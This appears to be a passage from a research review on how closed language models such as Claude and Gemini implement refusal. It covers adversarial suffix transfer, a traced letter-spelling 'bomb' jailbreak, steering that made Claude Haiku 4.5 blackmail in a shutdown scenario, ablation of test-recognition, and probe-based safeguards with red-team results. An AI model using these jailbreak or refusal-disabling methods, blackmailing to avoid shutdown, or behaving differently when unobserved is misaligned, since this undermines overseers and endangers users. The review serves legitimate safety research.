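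A suffix that interferes with how a model reads a request could defeat quite different refusal mechanisms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suffix draws so much of the model's attention that only a tenth of the request's harmfulness gets through. In model S, which has one refusal score, a score of 5 becomes 0.5. In model R, which has three, scores of (6, 3, 0) become (0.6, 0.3, 0). Both models refuse only when a score exceeds 1, so both answer. The suffix suppresses S's refusal direction, as Arditi's group saw in Qwen, and its success on R could lead an observer to conclude wrongly that R also has just one direction.

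Attention is a plausible place for such a shared weakness, because both Arditi's and Ben-Tov's experiments traced the suffix's effect to it, and it comes before refusal. Any language model that uses attention to bring the request into its reply could have this weakness, however it refuses. Transfer to a closed model would then be about as likely with several refusal directions as with one, so it would be little evidence for either. Transfer would favour a single direction more strongly if suffixes work mainly by cancelling one particular direction, and the GCG search that rewarded push gives weak support for cancellation. Researchers have also tried attacks aimed specifically at the refusal direction on closed models, but these too reach the model as text and could succeed for any of the reasons above.

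### Why failed transfer is weak evidence

Failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because suffixes often fail between models that refuse by the same mechanism. Llama-2 7B and 13B both have a refusal direction by Arditi's tests, and Meta trained them similarly. Yet when Lin and colleagues used suffixes from the 7B model on the 13B model, it answered only 1.4% of requests.

They traced one of these failures by measuring how much each token influenced the model's prediction of the request's intent. They added a short phrase that prompted the model to name the intent, then removed one token at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. This measures influence, not attention weights. The suffix accounted for 63% of the total influence in Llama-2 7B and 35% in the 13B. The two most revealing words in the request accounted for 15% in the 7B and 26% in the 13B, compared with 58% in both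 models without the suffix.

Lin and colleagues attribute the low transfer rate to overfitting, meaning that the search had exploited details of the source model's weights that other models don't share. To check this, they swapped the two halves of the suffix. Its influence on the source model, Llama-2 7B, fell from 63% to 40%, and the model went back to refusing. A suffix that fragile could easily fail on another model for reasons unrelated to refusal. These percentages all come from a single worked example, but the low transfer rate was measured on a benchmark of 520 requests.

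Transfer can also work in only one direction. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, suffixes built on Llama-3.2 1B often worked on Qwen2.5 3B, but suffixes built on Qwen almost never worked on Llama. If two models share a mechanism, they share it in both directions, so the mechanism alone can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to Llama-3.2's stronger safety training, and say that suffixes from a model that is harder to jailbreak tend to work on an easier one.

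An attack can fail to transfer between two models that share a refusal mechanism if one refuses more strongly. Suppose both models refuse when a harm score along one direction exceeds 1, and a suffix lowers that score by 4 in either model. If a request scores 4.5 in the open model, the suffix lowers it to 0.5 and the model answers. If the closed model has had more safety training and gives the same request a score of 6, the suffix lowers it only to 2 and the model refuses. Closed frontier models may well be in this position, since their developers have had years to train against known attacks.

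The result of a transfer test also depends on how many suffixes and replies it includes. Most of Ben-Tov's suffixes for Gemma 2 worked on more than 2% of the harmful instructions, while the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, so a test with a few suffixes could easily miss the ones that transfer. In Angell's data, nearly one attack in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score across ten replies to the same prompt, so an experimenter who collected one reply per attack would sometimes record a failure where another attempt would have succeeded.

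Meade and colleagues, Lin's group and the Qwen experiment all found suffixes that failed to transfer between open models. A suffix is therefore likely to fail on GPT-5 or Claude whether or not the model has a refusal direction, even without considering its filters. Failure would be stronger evidence that a closed model lacks a refusal direction if suffixes transferred reliably between open models that have one.

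Angell's results do suggest one narrower use for failed transfer. When two models were highly similar, an attack's strength on one always predicted its success on the other reasonably well. So if an attack's strength on an open model did not predict its success on a closed one, the two models probably represent ordinary prompts differently. But that test needs enough successes on the closed model to compare with the failures. The regression for suffixes moving from Qwen to Llama-3.2 showed no significant effects, probably because so few of them worked, and the most robust closed models would pose the same problem.

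## What developers found when they traced refusal in their own models

A closed model's developer can read and change its activations directly, while outsiders have to infer its internals from its replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done this several times since 2024 and published some of the results. These results are the most direct public evidence on whether closed models refuse the way open ones do.

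The first step was to find features in a production model, one sold to customers. In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026), a short summary of that work, mentions features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias, and reports that the researchers could steer the model with the features they found. So two tools from the open-model studies, features and steering, also worked on a closed model. But to trace how a request leads to a refusal, researchers also need to know which features activate which others.

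### How an attribution graph works

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight production model.

The researchers first trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds its own input, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. This one has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" whose features are easier to interpret than the original neurons, each of which tends to serve several unrelated purposes.

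The replacement model does not behave exactly like the original, so for each prompt Lindsey and colleagues measured the differences between the two and added them back as "error nodes", which correct the totals but have no interpretation. They kept the original model's attention heads and fixed their attention patterns to those recorded on that prompt.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt, and error nodes. As an invented example, suppose a feature for harmful requests receives a total input of 10, with 6 from a feature for a dangerous chemical, 3 from a feature for user requests, and 1 from an error node. The researchers can then explain 90% of the input, but not the other 10%. In an attribution graph, each feature is a node and each contribution is an arrow. Lindsey and colleagues started from one word of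 the model's reply, worked backwards, deleted the nodes that contributed little, and grouped similar features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the grouped features in Claude itself, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, and checked whether the reply changed as predicted. For example, when Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". Replacing them with "California" features changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

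Some of these checks cannot fail, because the technique holds early activations at the altered values, which forces any feature before a certain layer to respond as the graph predicts. The informative result is the effect on the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases from that quarter.

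### A refusal, step by step

Lindsey and colleagues' main example of refusal is a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude would write one for either product alone, but refused to write one for both because mixing them releases a toxic gas. Claude's refusals very often begin with "I", so the researchers traced the computation backwards from that word.

Features for the two products activated features for the danger of mixing them. The danger features, together with others that represent a human-assistant conversation, activated a group for harmful requests. This group activated another for "the assistant should refuse", which activated features that make the model write "I". The graph also contained features for warning the user, but the assistant and refusal features inhibited them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that post-training had pushed the model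 so strongly towards its standard refusal that the model suppressed an otherwise appropriate warning.

They then suppressed three of the groups in turn.

| Features suppressed | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant conversation | An immediate warning |

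The second row is the nearest equivalent to Arditi's ablation. As in Arditi's work, suppressing a general signal for harmful requests stopped the standard refusal. But Haiku wrote a safety notice instead of the advertisement, because information about the danger reached the reply by another route. In this case, removing refusal was not enough to produce compliance. It is unclear how much this difference matters, since this is one reply to one prompt, and a safety notice is a natural response to a request that mainly endangers the person asking.

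Suppressing the danger features made the model comply, but those features concern particular cleaning products. Suppressing them removes the information that makes the request harmful, and would presumably not affect a refusal about hacking, whereas Arditi's single direction affected refusals on many subjects.

The two interventions are also hard to compare because they differ in strength and reach. Directional ablation reduces a signal to zero in both the request and the reply. Lindsey and colleagues pushed features to minus two or three times their normal value, but only in the request. The advertisement eventually included a warning because the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the model's own reply activated the danger features again. Lindsey and colleagues do not report repeating Arditi's experiment on Haiku.

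### How general "harmful request" features arise

A graph for one prompt cannot show how refusal works in general, but the transcoder can also be used to estimate how strongly each feature tends to affect every other one across all prompts. Lindsey and colleagues started from a general harmful-request feature and followed these connections upstream to features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail. The features for particular harms respond mostly to ordinary text of the kind used in pre-training, while the general feature responds to many kinds of harmful request, but typically only inside a conversation with an assistant.

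They propose that the model learns about separate kinds of harm during pre-training, and that post-training connects these to a general feature that triggers refusal. As evidence, they note that transcoders trained only on pre-training text contained very few refusal features. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a transcoder has little chance to learn a refusal feature from text in which no assistant refuses anything, even if the model has one. Comparing Claude before and after post-training would test the explanation better, and two later Anthropic studies made comparisons of this kind.

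Outsiders can do similar tracing in open models. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a method that starts with the refusal direction and computes how changes to earlier activations would alter it. The method then ranks sparse autoencoder features by how closely they match the most influential change, and steers with the top candidates to check that they cause refusal. Someone with access to Haiku's internals could use this method to learn whether a refusal direction there receives its input from the same harm features that Lindsey and colleagues found.

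To see how many features take part in refusal, Lindsey and colleagues also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from a public benchmark. Several dozen features consistently influenced refusals. Their output directions fell loosely into several groups by subject, and the researchers concluded that refusal in Haiku is more complicated than one yes-or-no classifier. They compare this with the concept cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found in open models. The result also resembles Joad's finding of a shared core of latents with a longer tail of subject-specific ones.

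Refusal can involve several dozen features and still be controlled by a single direction. If most harmful requests activated the features in roughly the same proportions, their combined effect would lie along one line, and ablating that line would remove the effect. The invented model R behaves this way when its three scores are equal. Joad's mixed direction, which reversed most refusals in three open models, comes close. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of Haiku. They describe the mechanism as a funnel, with many harm features feeding into a few general ones, and ask how wide the narrowest part is. In Steel's terms, they had located a likely bottleneck but had not measured it.

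Haiku's harmful-request features often fired on the line breaks between the user's request and the start of the reply, which is also where Arditi's group found the refusal direction in open models. The shared location is some evidence of a shared design, but it may only reflect that these are the last tokens a model processes before choosing its first word.

Lindsey and colleagues consider their interventions on Haiku consistent with a direction that mediates refusal, but suggest that this direction may represent harm in general more than refusal itself, a possibility Arditi and colleagues had left open. In Haiku, harmful-request features come before refusal features, and it was suppressing the harmful-request features that stopped the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also suggest that Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the open models, so that researchers have to intervene earlier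 to stop it refusing. That would make Haiku's refusal mechanism harder to disrupt, whereas under the first explanation it could be the same mechanism as in the open models, described differently.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

In Haiku, as in the open models that Joad and colleagues studied, refusals for lack of knowledge work differently from refusals about safety.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport an invented person named Michael Batkin plays, it declined to answer. By default, features that detect an assistant conversation activate a group of "can't answer" features. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress that group, so the model answers the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Refusal of a harmful request is different because something in the request has to trigger it.

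The interventions mostly fitted this account. Activating the "known answer" features for the invented person led Haiku to name a sport, most often chess. Activating the "can't answer" features to 20 times a reference level on the Michael Jordan question made Haiku 54% likely to begin a refusal. But activating the "unknown name" features did not cause a refusal, even at strengths that broke the model. Any effect also required strengths far above normal, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

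If the two kinds of refusal have separate causes, removing a signal for harm from Haiku would probably leave most of its "I don't know" replies intact.

### A jailbreak that half worked

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a jailbreak that sometimes got past Haiku's refusals. The prompt spelled "bomb" with the first letters of an innocent phrase, then told the model to put the letters together and immediately explain how to make one. Haiku refused at once when asked directly, but with this prompt it wrote the word, began to give instructions, and refused after one sentence.

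The graph for the direct request resembles the one for bleach and ammonia. Features for "bomb" and "make" activated features for making a bomb, then features for dangerous requests, and finally the refusal.

In the jailbreak, Haiku assembled the word "bomb" without first forming the concept. Separate features each pushed the output towards one or more letters, and no feature for "bomb" connected them. Haiku usually spelled the word correctly but had about a 10% chance of getting the ending wrong. Once the word was part of its own reply, features for bombs became active, but two features associated with harmful requests reached only about 30% and 10% of their level for the direct request. Haiku continued because it was following the instruction to explain how to do something.

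The chance that Haiku would turn to a refusal rose and fell over the next few words.

| Point in the reply | Chance of turning to a refusal |
|---|---|
| Just after the dangerous word | Negligible |
| After the model restates the request | About 5% |
| One word into the instructions | About 30% |
| Further into the same sentence | Very low |
| At the end of the sentence | High; the likeliest next word is "However" (59%) |

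By the time Haiku had restated the request, its features for making a bomb were at about 80% of their normal level, so the relevant information was present several words before the model refused. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model's tendency to finish a grammatical sentence had delayed the refusal.

To check that Haiku had failed to connect "bomb" with "make", the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb just after the model wrote "bomb". The chance that the next sentence would begin with "I", as refusals often do, rose to 85%. Activating general features for bombs, at up to 50 times their normal strength, raised the chance of refusal to only 6%. The refusal depends on what the user wants to do with the bomb as well as on the subject.

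In the other test, setting the "new sentence" features to zero should have prevented the refusal. With attention patterns held fixed, it only changed the wording, and Haiku began its refusal with "I" instead of "However". When attention could adjust, Haiku kept giving the instructions. So the end of a sentence mattered because it changed where the model attended, and attribution graphs do not trace the causes of attention.

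That gap complicates any comparison with open models, where attention is central to refusal. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, used 120 pairs of prompts to study safety refusals and political censorship in nine models from six developers. In each model, one attention head read the relevant content and triggered other heads that strengthened the signal towards refusal. Swapping that head's output between paired prompts changed the outcome much more than chance would explain. Haiku's graphs take attention as given, so the absence of such a head from them is not evidence that Haiku lacks one.

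Like the optimized suffixes that Arditi and Ben-Tov studied in open models, the jailbreak acted on Haiku through attention and kept the signal for harm weak while the model was choosing its first words. However, the suffixes drew attention away from a plain request, whereas the hidden word prevented Haiku from recognising the request in the first place. Lindsey and colleagues warn that other jailbreaks probably work in other ways.

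### The same refusal for a different reason

Lindsey's group had expected to compare this partial success with a similar prompt that failed, which spelled the word out with a space between each letter instead of hiding it in a phrase. Haiku refused, with a reply much like its answer to the direct request. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey traced the refusal and published their findings in the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of preliminary notes.

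The graph again led from "bomb" to harmful requests to refusal, but it contained no features for making a bomb, which had been the main cause of refusal in the other two prompts. This suggested that replacing "make" with another verb would not matter. Chen and Lindsey changed the request to ask how to detect a bomb, which is harmless, and Haiku still refused. Its reply began with the same sentence as before, which wrongly implied that the user wanted to build one. When they made the same change to the partly successful jailbreak, Haiku answered in full. It also answered a plain question about detecting bombs, but refused one in which only the word "bomb" was spelled out.

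So the failed jailbreak had made Haiku refuse more than it otherwise would have. From the transcripts alone, it had looked like an intermediate case in which the model was closer to complying but still refused. Researchers discovered this mistake by testing harmless variants that they chose using the graph.

Chen and Lindsey could also explain why the first sentence was inaccurate. The model had begun with the words of a refusal and then had to name something to refuse. When they suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the features for saying "making" fell to 1% of their original level, and the model instead declined to identify or detect individuals. When they suppressed the refusal features, the model wrote about bomb detection, the actual subject of the question.

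The researchers could not explain why Haiku refused in the first place. One "bomb" feature promoted several features for harmful requests, but the "bomb" feature was even more active on the plain question about detecting bombs, which Haiku answered. When the researchers traced the early harmful-request features back by other paths, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the spelled-out word resembled jailbreaks that Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support this.

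If that guess is right, Haiku has at least two ways of activating its harmful-request features, one that depends on what the user wants to do and another that depends on the form of the prompt. The open-model experiments by Arditi's group would not have separated them, because their harmful requests were mostly written in plain language. Both routes seem to lead to the same features, which would make those features a good place to intervene. But the error nodes might also affect the refusal directly, without going through those features, and the graph doesn't show how much.

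This is a small example of the problem posed by two models with identical transcripts. Here one model produced nearly identical refusals by two processes, and a handful of harmless questions could distinguish the processes. Someone without access to the model's internals could have asked the same questions but would have had no particular reason to.

### One feature that suppresses correct answers

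The November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* contains the closest match to a single switch. Purvi Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a set of 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

Guessing between two options gives 50%, so Haiku was not reliably choosing the wrong answer. A model that knew the right answer and deliberately concealed it should have scored well below 50%. Goel and colleagues found that a feature marking the correct answer was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, but the attention heads that normally carry the correct answer forward attended about equally to both options.

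One feature was largely responsible for the reduced attention to the correct answer. The researchers call it "refuse and redirect" because it is active when Claude detects harm in a request and offers a safer alternative. It interacts with features for harmful phrases in a way that lowers attention. In one of the relevant heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The feature had no notable interaction with the one marking the correct answer, so it reduced attention to whatever looked harmful and only incidentally to the correct answer.

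Steering the "refuse and redirect" feature downwards restored accuracy to 93%, as did steering only its effect on some attention heads in the middle layers. Steering the corresponding harm feature downwards on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, although steering it upwards on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model assesses harm across many layers and then combines the result in "refuse and redirect", which one intervention can disable. They also found that the unexplained remainder of the activations interacts with this feature.

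The result resembles Arditi's in that a single internal direction controlled a behaviour learned in training. It also agrees with the open-model evidence that a model can recognise harm without acting on it. But choosing a wrong answer differs from refusing to answer, and Goel and colleagues did not report whether steering the feature also stops Haiku from refusing harmful requests. The base model, before post-training, scored 100% with or without the harmful statement. This is better evidence that post-training plays a role than the transcoder comparison is, though the mechanism may have existed in the base model and only come into use later.

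Goel's group also looked for other cases where the same feature reduces attention. They found that it is active when users list medical symptoms, which Claude tends to answer by recommending a doctor. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and Claude offered a template for a real one. These preliminary observations suggest that one feature may take part in several kinds of withholding.

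### Newer and larger Claude models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is no longer representative of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports "large safety improvements" over it, so the newer model's refusal circuits may differ.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes an experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Goel, Kauvar and Turner found several features related to desperation and steered each one upwards. One made the model blackmail the person, and the others had no effect.

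Before steering, the effective feature was active on similar text to the others and promoted similar words. However, it fed into features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing it. The researchers then tested whether such connections help to identify the effective feature. They asked another Claude model to rank the candidates in ten groups, where 0 would be a perfect ranking and 0.5 is what random guessing would give. The model scored 0.457 with only example texts and 0.355 when it also had the connections and promoted words, which is better but still poor.

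Here, steering overturned a refusal in a more recent closed model, but Goel's group did this by adding a motive, not by removing a refusal signal. The result also matters for all of the earlier ones, because names such as "harmful request" come from the text on which a feature is active. Two features that seem to mean the same thing can have very different effects, so a feature in Haiku may not do the same thing as a feature in Llama with the same name.

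In July 2026, Anthropic extended the work to larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a new method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how to estimate which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers computed

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the activation at that layer, h_final is the activation at the last layer, and the average runs over positions in 1,000 texts. J records how a small change at the layer tends to carry through to the output. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into words, as the model does at its last layer, gives a ranked list. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate what an activation generally leads the model to say from what it happens to do in one context.

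When the researchers compared a model before and after post-training, safety concerns appeared on these lists while the post-trained model was still reading the user's message. This is consistent with the timing in open models and in Haiku, where features for harmful requests are active before the reply starts. When the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply that went against the model's preferences and had the model continue it, the word "but" appeared on the list. Andriushchenko's group used similar forced openings to get past Claude 3 Opus's refusals, so a model may still represent an objection internally while it complies.

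On some alignment tests, the lists contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and ablating the representations of these words in a closed developer's model brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. The ablation removed the model's recognition of a test, not a refusal direction. A model that refuses partly because it has recognised a test could refuse less often in real use.

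### Selection and replication

All of these results come from Anthropic's work on Claude, and those on refusal and jailbreaks come mainly from one small model. Because the sample is a single developer, the rule used earlier for Arditi's 13 models rules out only exception rates above 95%. Even a perfect match between Claude and the open models would therefore be weak evidence about GPT or Gemini.

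The evidence from Claude comes from few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues traced one bleach-and-ammonia request and one jailbreak in detail. The 200-prompt study is broader, but it measured which features were influential without changing them. Tracing more prompts would be laborious. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The reasoning that current models write before they answer runs to thousands of words.

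Developers also choose what to publish, and this can weaken evidence even when every published result is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trace of a prompt agrees with the open-model account 80% of the time if the mechanism is shared and 40% of the time if it is not. If researchers choose one prompt in advance and its trace agrees, the likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a 50% probability of a shared mechanism to 67%. If they instead trace five prompts and publish only the best match, at least one trace will agree 99.97% of the time if the mechanism is shared and 92% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.08, and the probability rises only to 52%.

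Lindsey and colleagues say their examples are a biased sample, chosen for being understandable and interesting. That is probably less harmful here than choosing examples that agree with findings from open models. Chen and Lindsey also published a failed explanation that ran against the earlier account, which a company that only wanted to reassure people would have had little reason to do. The more serious gap may be the experiments that a developer runs but never describes. A reliable way to switch off refusal in Claude would be useful to anyone who stole its weights, so Anthropic would have good reason to keep an ablation result private whether it succeeded or failed. The lack of such a result in these papers is therefore not a sign that an attempt failed.

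Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because they have neither its activations nor the transcoder. Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs, but in the April notes, Chen and Lindsey warned that some features in them misleadingly seem to be specifically about making bombs, because the open dataset behind the displayed examples was too narrow. One of these features was more active on a username containing the letters "bomb" than on a request for instructions. The researchers had labelled it correctly using internal data that readers could not see.

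Anthropic invited outside comment on its July paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes contributions from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work. Commentary can test the paper's reasoning, but it is not an independent measurement. Outsiders can also run the published method on open models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example. This checks whether the method works and could show whether open models give readings similar to those Anthropic reports, but it cannot verify the readings from Claude.

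Outsiders can check only the claims about behaviour. Anyone with access to Claude 3.5 Haiku could ask how to detect a bomb, first with "bomb" written normally and then letter by letter, and see whether the model refuses only the second question. They could not check whether the cause lies in the error nodes.

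## What activation probes in production models show

A probe takes little enough compute to run on every conversation, unlike a trace of a single prompt. Anthropic and Google have both published error rates for probes on their closed models. These results are relevant to one of the five claims about closed models, that a probe can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### How a linear probe works

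A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation x by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

z = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the text is harmful. With w = (2, −1), b = −1 and x = (1.5, 0.5), z is 1.5 and p is 82%.

To train the probe, researchers run the language model on texts labelled harmful or harmless and record the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until p is high for the harmful texts and low for the harmless ones. They also choose a threshold for p above which the probe raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

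The probe's weights w define a direction, as the difference-in-means method of Arditi and colleagues does. But they kept a direction only if removing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them, while a probe's direction only has to classify the examples correctly.

### Readable and used

Information is readable in a model if a probe can recover it from the activations, and used if the model's behaviour depends on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how researchers between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many properties that probes could read, such as sentence length and syntactic categories. They caution that interpreting what the presence of such information proves requires care. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, notes that a probe can be very accurate even if later computations in the model don't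 use the information it recovers.

Suppose one layer's activation has two coordinates (the numbers here are invented). The first records how harmful a request is. The second records the decision to refuse, and the model refuses if it exceeds 1. An undisguised harmful request produces (5, 4), so the model refuses. A disguised version produces (5, 0.5), so the model answers. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2.5 gives both requests a 92% probability of being harmful. Setting the first coordinate to zero at this layer would change the probe's output but not the model's decision, which is already recorded in the second coordinate.

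### Harmfulness and refusal in open models

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found something similar in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the reply. By either position, the model has processed the whole request, but refusal depends heavily on the formatting tokens. Leaving them out reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

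At each position, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations of requests that the model handled wrongly. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last formatting token, the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

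Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the first position by averaging this comparison over all layers. The table shows how often the detector still classified a request as harmful when the model had answered it.

| Model | Plain harmful request | With optimized suffix | In a jailbreak template | Reworded to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 93.9% | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.3% | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
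| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Llama-2 is the clearest case of a model that represents a request as harmful and answers it anyway. In the other two models, the detector missed over 40% of the plain harmful requests that the model had answered, so the models may have answered some of these because they did not represent them as harmful. The detector correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not simply labeling everything harmful.

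Fine-tuning further separated the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer other harmful requests too, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. A probe for harm could therefore work just as well on a model whose refusals had been removed.

They also tested whether the model uses the harmfulness signal. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction, but it was much less effective in the other two models. In a second test, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This is good evidence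 that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, because pushing the model towards refusing could also make it more likely to answer "No", which would hide a change in judgement.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* separated harm from refusal in another way, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, the researchers identified the 20 features that most affected refusal. They classed the features that appeared in all seven sets (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Setting the harm features to minus three times their normal value reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. So the harm features contribute to refusal,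 as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The study also compared openly harmful requests with versions reworded to look innocent. When Llama answered a reworded request, its refusal features were 40% less active and its harm features only 10% less active. In Gemma the drops were 73% and 49%, so Gemma also represented the reworded requests as much less harmful.

The separation in this study depends partly on how the researchers defined the two groups. A feature for harm in general would appear in all seven categories and so count as a refusal feature. Haiku has such features. Both groups also came from a shortlist of features close to the refusal direction. Zhao's comparison of misclassified requests avoids these problems, but its division by position only partly matches Haiku. Haiku's harmful-request features were often active at the formatting tokens, where Zhao's group found mainly refusal.

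The sparse-autoencoder study also tested probes on disguised harmful requests that the models had answered. It trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless requests. Because the aim was to predict refusal, it scored them as correct when they grouped the disguised requests with the harmless ones. An ordinary linear probe on Llama did this for only 3% of them. This does not establish that the other 97% were still recognisably harmful, because the test contained no harmless requests, and a probe that called everything harmful would have scored about the same. A random baseline also gave almost the same result.

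### Anthropic's probe on Claude

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe takes the activations of every layer, joined into one list, and updates its score as the model writes. The researchers wanted to block harmful replies without running a second language model on every conversation. They estimated that a probe on all layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

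Each training label applied to a whole conversation. If two conversations share a harmless beginning and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's score towards 50% on the shared part. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position by the probe's harm score there, so that positions with low scores had almost no influence. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not trigger a flag. The labels came from another Claude model that Anthropic had trained to detect such content, so the probe learned to reproduce that model's classifications.

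They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract weapons information from a protected model. They set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes on fewer layers did worse.

The 1.4% probably understates the share of harmful exchanges that the probe missed. An attack counted only if it produced a harmful reply, so attempts that the model itself refused would also lower the rate. The red-teaming campaigns in the paper targeted other Claude models, so Sonnet 4 was probably processing many replies that it had not written. In that case, the result shows that a probe can detect harmful text from Sonnet 4's activations, but not that Sonnet 4 recognised harm while deciding whether to answer.

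The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the classifiers did, so it may partly be detecting a conversation's subject instead of its danger. The test attacks were collected in advance, cut to at most 20,000 tokens, and not designed to get past this probe.

Anthropic then built a probe into a safeguard for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the two scores together led to refusal in 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on. In about 198,000 attempts to break the combined system, red-teamers found one attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in substantial detail. An earlier system with two classifiers and no probe had five such failures in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about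 1.7 failures, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. The combined result is also weak evidence of how well the probe works alone.

### Google's probes on Gemini

Google's results extend the evidence to a second developer and another kind of harm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one middle layer, and only for the user's input. The training data consisted of short prompts and synthetic conversations, and the tests included several kinds of input not found in that data.

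The table compares two linear probes, the non-linear probe that the researchers chose for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge the text. The first linear probe averages its score over all tokens. The second uses the same weights but takes the highest value of a running average. The non-linear probe passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it.

| Input | Linear, overall average | Linear, highest running average | Non-linear probe | Gemini as judge |
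|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
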